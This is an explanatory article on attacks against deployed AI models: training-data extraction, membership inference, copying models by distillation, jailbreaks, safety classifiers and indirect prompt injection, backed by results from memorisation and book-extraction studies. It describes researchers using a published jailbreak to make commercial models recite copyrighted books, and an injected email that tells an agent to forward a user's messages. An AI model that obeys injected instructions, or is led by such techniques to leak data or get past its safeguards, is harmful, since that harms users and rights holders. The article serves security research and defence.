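# Misuse of deployed AI models: extracting training data, copying models and jailbreaking

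## What can an attacker take from an AI model, and what access does it require?

A deployed AI model is one that its developer, the organisation that trained it, has made available for other people to use. Most people use it through a chat window, while programs use an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns the model's answers. In both cases, the model itself usually stays on machines the developer controls. A user who sends the right requests can still get things the developer never meant to provide: passages of the text the model was trained on, a working imitation of the model, or help with tasks the developer has tried to block.

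The field that studies such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Its standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. The March 2025 edition is still current. The attacks it covers exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, so there is often no faulty line of code to fix. "Attacker" is a neutral word in this field and covers both a doctoral student checking a privacy claim and a fraudster.

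### One request, step by step

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on a developer's language model, and a customer types, "Can I cancel a transfer?" Software first adds a system prompt before the question. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or the bank, such as to discuss only banking and keep answers short, and is usually invisible to the customer. Software then converts the combined text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number.

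Vassilev and colleagues trace many security weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Training can teach a model to give the system prompt more weight than the customer's message, but nothing in the model's architecture enforces this.

The tokens next pass through the weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training has fixed and that determine how the model behaves. Out of this calculation comes one raw score, or logit, for every token the model could write next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

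*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Imagine that only three were possible, "Yes", "Usually" and "No", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The software draws one token at random according to these odds, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next token, until the answer is complete. Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers on different occasions, and a model may decline a request once and grant it the next time. Researchers therefore tend to report how often an attack works.

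Developers can also screen exchanges with a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The classifier first judges the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens while the model is still writing. It judges each batch together with the prompt, because an answer in agreed code words can look harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer. To save money, a cheaper classifier can screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. For this first screening, Anthropic uses a probe that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to the logits.

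The slowest layer monitors accounts and patterns of use, often after the conversation has ended. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* justifies this policy by the need to research jailbreaks and reduce the harm from them. An account's record can also change how a model responds to the same request. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's Astra model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help to accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

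### What training puts into the weights

Everything an attacker might want from the model itself entered its weights during training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up language, facts and skills this way, some of them dangerous, and memorises some passages word for word. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions or people's judgements of which answer is better. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

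All these stages adjust the same weights. Refusal training makes a harmful answer improbable, but the knowledge behind that answer can remain in the model. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat safety training as a target for attackers trying to "recover or re-enable" harmful capabilities. A developer could instead remove the dangerous material before pretraining, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may make the model worse at generalising and at recognising harmful content.

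### The targets and the people who want them

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. Two of the four goals amount to sabotage. An availability breakdown stops other people from using a system, and an integrity violation makes the system perform wrongly. The other two goals cover misuse by someone who wants something from the model. A privacy compromise gives the attacker restricted or proprietary information, where "privacy" covers a company's secrets about its model as well as a patient's medical record. Misuse enablement gets around the technical limits on what the system will produce.

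**Training data.** Training data extraction means prompting a model so that it outputs examples it was trained on. Criminals can use extracted names, email addresses and phone numbers, and litigants can use extracted text as evidence that a developer trained on their work. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles from language models. A weaker attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data, but that can still be damaging. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in it also learns that the person has the disease.

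Competitors have an obvious motive to copy a good model, since it is expensive to build and cheap to query. A state that wants its own AI industry to catch up has much the same motive. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker as an outsider with API access and a limited number of queries, who collects prompts and answers and trains a second model to match them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. According to the survey, recovering the complete weights through the API remains impractical for models with billions of parameters, so an outsider can realistically copy only the model's behaviour and perhaps some details of its design.

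Sources define "model extraction" differently. NIST reserves the term for attacks that reveal a model's architecture or parameters, while Zhao and colleagues use it for copying behaviour, recovering training data and stealing prompts. A success rate for "model extraction" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the attacker was trying to do.

System prompts are a borderline case. NIST has a separate name for taking them, prompt extraction, and notes that companies may regard them as commercial secrets. Anthropic publishes its own and does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal them. A small firm whose whole product is a prompt for another company's model would probably want to keep that prompt secret.

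**Blocked content.** Criminals and state hackers may want help with malicious software, and developers worry most about help with weapons capable of mass casualties. But many people who try to get around a model's safeguards mean no harm. Some are curious, some are researchers testing the safeguards, and some are security professionals, who have to find flaws in programs to repair them, just as attackers do to break in. The developer usually sees only the request, and the same request can come from any of them.

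### Three levels of access

What an attacker can do depends heavily on what the developer lets users see. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "query access" for the ability to send requests to a model and receive its outputs. They add that some services reveal more than others by returning probabilities along with the text. An attacker who can alter the model's weights has "model control". They also classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between.

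| Access | Training data | The model | Blocked content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | Memorised passages that the model happens to output | Sample answers on which to train an imitation | Whatever gets past refusals, classifiers and monitoring |
| Answers with token probabilities | Also a measure of how strongly the model expected each token | Also a richer signal for the imitation, and numerical clues to the design | The same barriers, with more feedback on each attempt |
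| Downloaded weights | Unlimited private testing, though the data set itself is absent | The complete model | Only the refusal training, which further training can remove |

In the three-token example, an attacker who sees only text can estimate the 1.6% chance of "No" by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. It takes roughly a thousand repetitions to reduce the standard error to about a quarter of that figure. An API that returns probabilities can supply the number in a single reply. Probabilities are especially useful for membership inference, because many of its tests rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on. Developers can withhold the probabilities, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the defences, though they note that such restrictions can also interfere with legitimate uses.

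An attacker has much more control over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer has no user account to monitor and cannot make the user run a classifier beside the model. The weights retain the model's refusal training, but the user can remove it with further training, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. Even so, the user lacks some of the knowledge that a white-box attacker is assumed to have, because the weights do not include a list of the training data, and finding out what the model was trained on still takes work.

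Some services fall between these levels. A developer may let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers, which gives them some control over the model without letting them download it. Some attacks that researchers developed on open-weight models also worked on closed models, which they could reach only through an API.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. NIST classes it as a direct prompting attack, which the system's own user carries out through query access. The definition by Vassilev and colleagues includes getting past a model's refusals, but Anthropic has used a narrower one. In June 2026, after a researcher had coaxed Fable 5 into continuing despite its refusals, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The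 company argued that a true jailbreak would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, and that its classifiers keep working when a refusal fails. This is a fair point about the danger, but the narrower definition is also convenient for a developer because fewer incidents count as jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new method for each one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which unblocks only requests that are probably harmless but that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block as a safety margin.

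Cunningham and colleagues adopt an existing definition of a universal jailbreak as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in one domain. When they report universal attacks, however, they count only those that succeeded on all eight of their test questions, which were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on six questions would meet the definition but be counted only in their separate tally of high-risk vulnerabilities, which starts at six.

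These distinctions can have large consequences. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a technique that Anthropic described as a potential narrow jailbreak. Two weeks later the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the technique's exact severity "remains contested".

### Two neighbouring problems

An intruder who breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights has stolen the model too, but by ordinary hacking. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as remedies. Encryption makes a stolen file harder to use, but it doesn't stop a paying customer from training a rival model on the model's answers.

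The other problem is indirect prompt injection. An AI agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, reads a lot of text that its user did not write. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, such as an email telling the agent to forward the user's messages to a stranger. This works because the agent, like the bank's chatbot, receives instructions and data through a single channel. Some of the techniques overlap with jailbreaking, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas here the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim.

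## Why do models memorise some of their training data?

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that, at each position in a real text, the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. If a web page reads "My phone number is 555-6789", learning how English sentences work lowers the loss on that page, and so does memorising the digits.

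The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small changes per token compound quickly. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90% will produce the passage about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per token, it will do so about three times in five. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, loosely describe memorisation as unusually high probability on specific sequences from the training data. They add that researchers typically can't identify where or how a model stores a particular passage.

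Models start to memorise their training data before they overfit, although people often take memorisation for a symptom of overfitting. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new text. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) and measured how much the models had memorised before their performance on unseen text began to decline. Larger models had generally memorised more by then. One model that they followed through training memorised nouns and numbers sooner than verbs and adjectives, which is a concern for privacy. Their measure is loose, since it counts every training token that the model's first choice gets right, including tokens that any good model would predict.

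A model can do well on new text and still have memorised some of its training passages, because a small number of perfectly stored passages hardly changes the average loss. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested 20 open models on passages from their own training data. For most passages the models got few of the tokens right, but there was a sharp spike in the number they reproduced completely.

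### Why accuracy may require it

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model can't be as accurate as possible without some memorisation. The argument concerns models that label examples, such as by naming the species of a bird in a photograph. Suppose the data falls into many small groups, such as one species seen from one angle, and a few groups are common while many are rare. The training set will then contain exactly one example from many of the groups. If the rest of the data gives no clue to such an example's label, the learning algorithm can only memorise the label or get it wrong.

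Memorising a single example helps if its group has a true frequency of around 1/*n*, because more examples from that group are likely to turn up later. It doesn't help if the example is an outlier that will never recur. The algorithm can't distinguish these cases from one example. When the distribution has a long tail, groups with frequencies around 1/*n* make up a substantial share of all the data, so ignoring single examples reduces accuracy. To avoid this loss, the algorithm has to memorise the outliers too.

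Feldman defines the memorisation of example *i* as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(*i*) = P(correct label for *i*, after training on all the data) − P(correct label for *i*, after training without *i*)

A large value, say above 0.5, means that the algorithm gets the label right only because the example was in the training set. To estimate how much avoiding this would increase the error rate, Feldman takes 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common) and draws 50,000 examples. About 17% of them are the only example from their group. An algorithm that fails to fit such examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate. With ten equally common labels, the best achievable rate is about 15%.

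*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, reports that later experiments on images and language support the theory, but says it is unclear how far the result applies to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of features.

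For language models, I would not lean on the argument too heavily.

The argument concerns labels, and a model can store a rare fact without storing the exact wording of the page it came from. It also concerns examples that occur once, whereas the passages that language models reproduce word for word tend to occur many times. The argument helps explain why successful training methods allow memorisation, but does little to explain which passages models store.

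### Testing for extraction

Researchers usually measure memorisation by taking 100 tokens of text known to be in the training data, giving the model the first 50, and checking whether it returns the next 50 exactly. More generally, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a *k*-token string *p* followed by *s*, and the model produces *s* when given *p*. In the paper's data, 50 tokens came to about 25 words. The paper uses greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so each passage gets a yes or no.

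A tester may have a copy of the training data, which most attackers lack. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) calls memorised text "discoverable" if the exact training prefix elicits it, and "extractable" if any prompt does. An attacker without the data has to devise prompts and then confirm that the output is real. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier attack of this kind on GPT-2 found only 600 memorised examples from a 40 GB data set. When they prompted the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J with its own training text, they found that it had memorised at least 1% of its data set, the 825 GB Pile. The models and data sets differ, and people checked the 600 examples by hand, but much of the gap arises because the second test could use training text as prompts.

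Even a tester who has the training data can miss memorised text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of the target right. The correct next token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose the wrong one and the rest of the output diverged from the target. The yes-or-no test counts this as a failure, yet with random sampling the model produces the whole 50-token target 16.2% of the time.

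If a model reproduces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.162, the chance of at least one success is about 65% in six attempts and 95% in 17. A tester who can see the token probabilities can calculate *p* without running any attempts, by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens.

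The measured extraction rate depends heavily on the test. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile. They extracted 1.3% of the emails with greedy decoding, but 9.04% with random sampling and as many attempts as needed. They sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so some emails could never appear. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If an email counts as extracted only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing across all attempts, an attacker needs more than 17 attempts per email to match the greedy rate. A model might therefore leak less than a greedy test suggests if its developer limits repeated requests.

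### What raises memorisation

Carlini and colleagues identified three factors in memorisation by the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile. Memorisation rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of each factor.

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points, in a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text.
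- **Repetition.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the data, but did so much more often for heavily repeated ones. This is why developers remove duplicates.
- **Context.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages in that sample when given 50 tokens, and 65% when given 450.

Larger models are also better at predicting text in general, so the team ran the same prompts through GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of the effect was due to memorisation.

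The effect of repetition is harder to isolate in real data, because repeated text is often simple. In another family of models, passages that occurred 138 to 158 times were more extractable than passages that occurred 159 to 196 times, apparently because the less frequent ones consisted mainly of blank space. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into training data, choosing at random how many copies of each to add, from none to 256. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The larger model memorised more from the same number of copies. Models trained on the larger data set memorised less from the same number, so memorisation depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the rest of the data.

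Memorisation also depends on when the model sees a passage during training. When Wei and colleagues inserted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten it. Inserting text only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading it throughout training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that a lot of memorisation in the Pythia models happens early in training, which is compatible with Wei and colleagues' result if the passages that Pythia learned early kept recurring later.

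Among the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested, larger models in each family still memorise more, but memorisation rates differ by up to a factor of 100 between families. StarCoder, which trained only on code, reproduced nearly 10% of its passages. OLMo 3 has a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which the researchers attribute to OLMo 3's larger training set. An outsider who knows only a model's size therefore can't reliably predict how much of its training data it will reproduce.

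### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can memorise by training small models on strings of random tokens. Such strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Their information content is also known exactly: a token drawn from 2,048 equally likely possibilities carries 11 bits, so a string of 64 carries 704. The amount a model has stored is the strings' total information content minus the number of bits needed to encode them with the model's help, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives them. As the researchers added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

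At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so it could memorise only a tiny part of its training data. This is a rough extrapolation, as the random-string models had at most 20 million parameters. The number of bits per parameter also depends on the kind of data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 for random labels. Ordinary prose should take less space than random tokens, since a model that has learned English can already predict much of it.

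Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised it until they reached their capacity, then began to rely on patterns shared by many examples. On the largest data sets, which had been carefully deduplicated, the models completed training passages almost exactly as often as unseen ones. Morris and colleagues conclude that all successful extraction in that setting came from generalisation. This may not hold for commercial models, whose training data is rarely so free of duplicates.

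### When reproduction is evidence of memorisation

A model can continue a list of Roman numerals without having stored that list. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how common such cases are. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters, collected about 150,000 training passages that it could complete, deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also deleted text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. Of the passages that could still be completed, those they examined either had near-copies elsewhere in the data or followed simple patterns.

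Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, propose a control group as the remedy. They show why one is needed by asking a version of OLMo 2 to repeat supplied text word for word. The model succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of control passages, which were written after its training data ended. The first figure is therefore no evidence of memorisation, though without the control it might look like massive extraction.

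A matched control is text that the model can't have trained on but that resembles the tested text in source, format and length. Both sets go through the same procedure. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended, and gave the model 50 tokens of each. When they asked for only the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the controls implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore be ordinary predictability. The standard test asks for the next 50 tokens, and there the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so false positives inflated the count much less than in the shorter test.

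The same controls can also be used to judge a single passage. The tester computes the probability that the model gives to the passage and to each of *N* controls, and then works out

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (*N* + 1)

The tester declares the passage memorised if its p-value is at most 0.01. With 999 controls, the passage has to score higher than the tenth-highest control. If the controls are comparable to the passage, the test wrongly flags a passage from outside the training data at most 1% of the time. A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, since the model might reproduce it in response to another prompt.

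Cooper and colleagues think Liu and Morris go too far in treating extraction as unreliable evidence. They mainly object that a model trained on a near-copy has, for practical purposes, trained on the text. Against Liu, this is largely a dispute about definitions, since Liu and colleagues trace many of their surviving passages to near-copies. The dispute still matters in practice, because a model that reproduces a news article may have learned it from another site that quoted it, and a matched control can't show which source the model learned from.

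Good controls can also be hard to find, since authors who have died, such as Arthur Conan Doyle, will not write new books for comparison. For living authors, Cooper and colleagues compared a book in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a later book by the same author. They removed passages in the later book that quoted older works, and used the highest probability the model gave to any remaining passage as the threshold for memorisation. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but effectively none of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder. A threshold from one control book does not guarantee a false-positive rate, so these percentages are less reliable than the Wikipedia results.

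The thresholds for the books were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even at 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that beat the matched control and are also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable.

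## How much training data has been recovered from real products?

Most measurements so far come from open research models, whose training data anyone can inspect. Companies that sell access to their models rarely publish the training data, so a researcher who gets a passage that looks like training data out of a commercial product also has to show that the model trained on it. The number of passages counted as recovered depends a lot on how strict the standard of proof is.

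### GPT-2, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT

The first large demonstration was *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated 600,000 pieces of text with the model and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as whether GPT-2 gave the text a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They checked 1,800 of the highest-ranked pieces against the web and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data, and found memorised text in 604.

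Of the 604 examples, 46 contained names of people who were not in the news. Another 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. All of this information had been on public web pages. Some strings came from a single document that repeated them many times. The hit rate of one in three applies only to text the team had already picked out as suspicious, so it is a poor guide to GPT-2's ordinary output. The team left nearly all of the 600,000 texts unchecked, so 604 is not an estimate of everything GPT-2 had memorised.

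Two years later, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, showed that image generators also memorise training images. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the user's caption remains. The main target was Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, whose training images were publicly listed. The researchers took the 350,000 images that occurred most often in the training data and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption. If many of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably stored an image instead of composing new ones.

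This produced 94 close matches by an automatic measure and 109 by human judgement, or about three for every 10,000 images tried. Most were photographs of a recognisable person. The rate would presumably have been lower for images that occurred only once. But Google's Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images the team tried, each of which appeared only once in its training data. The same test on Stable Diffusion, using 10,000 unusual images, reproduced none. Removing duplicates therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

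ChatGPT was harder to test because its training data was secret and it had been trained to hold a conversation rather than continue whatever text it received. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023; later version at ICLR 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way around this alignment training. They used about nine terabytes of web text as a substitute for the secret data, and counted an output as extracted only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched this text exactly. With about $200 worth of requests to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest slightly over 4,000 characters.

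About 17% of the outputs the researchers checked for personal information contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers. This figure applies to outputs produced by the attack, and the rate in ordinary ChatGPT use would be far lower. The passage count is probably too low, because it excludes memorised text that was missing from the nine terabytes.

The researchers told OpenAI about the problem at the end of August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Shortly afterwards, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun answering requests like theirs with a warning that they might breach its terms.

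### Books from open-weight models

These early experiments recovered fragments. Whether a model can reproduce a long work is a separate question, which was easiest to test on open-weight models.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) ran the usual 50-token test on overlapping passages from whole books and calculated each model's chance of completing a passage exactly. Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with about 4% for Meta's original Llama of similar size. The share was much lower for most other books. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, it was about 0.1% with Llama 3.1 70B.

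The same team also generated almost the whole of the Harry Potter book from a short opening. They used beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step instead of committing to one. Customers usually can't run beam search on a commercial model through an API, and they also face refusal training and filters, so it was unclear whether the result would carry over to the products most people use.

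### Books from four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They ran the tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States, and the team had picked most of the 13 because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily.

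The experiment had two phases. First, the researchers gave the model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. They proceeded only if a single unbroken stretch of the reply matched at least 60% of the expected words. In the second phase, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused, said the book had ended, or had received a fixed number of requests. Gemini and Grok complied with the first phase without a jailbreak. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team used a jailbreak that other researchers had published.

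A model that writes tens of thousands of words from memory will drop a comma here and change a word there, so a test for exact matches would miss most of a nearly perfect copy. Ahmed and colleagues therefore devised a measure they call near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = *m* / |*B*|

Here |*B*| is the number of words in the book and *m* is the number of words recovered in long, closely matching passages. To find *m*, software first locates every run of words that appears identically, and in the same order, in the book and the output. It joins neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. Words in the gaps don't count towards *m*, so when six runs in one *Frankenstein* passage merge into a stretch of 150 words, only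 141 count.

The 100-word minimum is much stricter than the usual 50 tokens (about 38 words of English prose), so matches are less likely to be coincidental. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none got past the first phase.

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak used | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of second phase |
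|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading this table as a ranking of the four models. They tuned the settings separately for each model to get as much text as they could, and mostly report the best single run. "No jailbreak" also needs qualification for Gemini. Its API at first cut off some replies under a rule against reciting copyrighted material, and the team had to change its settings and requests to avoid this.

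Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less, even though the team had chosen books that it expected models to have memorised. For *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan, the first phase failed on all four models. The team extracted at least 94% of four books from Claude: Harry Potter, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The last two are in the public domain. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok came to about 3,700 words.

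GPT-4.1 was the hardest model to extract text from. It usually took many more attempts to jailbreak than Claude, often 10 to 1,000 times as many, and it always refused at some point in the second phase. With Harry Potter it stopped at the end of the first chapter. This was partly because it refused to continue, and it may have memorized more of the book. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and tried again after refusals. In an informal trial they also got the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* from ChatGPT's website, which they couldn't do reliably through the API.

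Near-verbatim recall does not count looser imitation. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, yet it wrote pages about the book's characters meeting the same pale creatures in the same wood. Such imitation might matter legally, because copyright can cover more than exact wording. Ahmed and colleagues noticed such imitation in the output of all four models but did not measure it.

The team notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days before publication. The first three acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, though Ahmed and colleagues do not claim their message was the reason. When the 90 days ran out on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some systems. All four developers have since released newer models, and the percentages can't be assumed to apply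 to them.

### Fine-tuning data and models that fill in gaps

Models learn novels during pretraining. A company may then fine-tune a model on its customer emails or support conversations, which are much more private than a published novel. The fine-tuning data set is also small, and training often goes through each record several times.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) studied how training data can be extracted from a newer kind of language model. A diffusion language model starts with a text in which some or all tokens are hidden. It fills them in over several steps, in any order rather than from left to right, using the words on both sides of each gap. The usual extraction test reveals only the beginning of a passage, so it makes little use of this ability.

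Wang and Asokan therefore let the attacker reveal any part of a training passage to the model, and counted the passage as extracted if the model filled in the rest correctly. They fine-tuned two open diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on several sets of 10,000 records and tested them on 100-token passages with 50 tokens revealed. Revealing 25 tokens at each end led to up to three times more exact extractions than revealing the first 50. When given an answer from the fine-tuning data and asked for the user's question, the models also reproduced some of the questions, which would concern any company that fine-tunes on its customers' conversations.

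Redacted documents are the most worrying case. Courts and regulators sometimes release records with the names and addresses blacked out, and an attacker with such a copy has all the text around each gap. On emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, having a model fill only these gaps recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many personal details as prompting it with just the beginning of the passage. LLaDA recovered 40.5% of email addresses this way. LLaMA-2-7B, a conventional model of similar size, recovered 35.9% when given only the text before the address.

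That comparison favours LLaDA, since it had the text on both sides. An attacker can also use the later text against a conventional model, by generating candidate addresses and keeping the one that makes the whole passage most probable. With that method, LLaMA-2-7B did better than LLaDA at reproducing the addresses. The evidence so far shows that a test designed for conventional models understates how much diffusion models leak, but it doesn't show that diffusion models leak more than conventional ones overall.

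All these rates come from models that Wang and Asokan trained for five passes over the data to produce enough memorisation to measure. They are not estimates of what a customer could get from a product. But a further round of fine-tuning on other data did not erase what the models had memorised earlier, which is likely to matter in practice.

### Does a model contain copies?

Extraction experiments matter in copyright cases because a passage that a model outputs may be an unlawful copy, and so may the memorised version in its weights. The second possibility is much more serious for developers. They can filter outputs, but if the weights are a copy, storing or distributing the model may infringe copyright even if no user ever sees the text.

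Developers usually reply that such output is rare and that someone has to provoke it. In *OpenAI and Journalism* (2024), its response to a lawsuit by *The New York Times*, OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug" and accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles.

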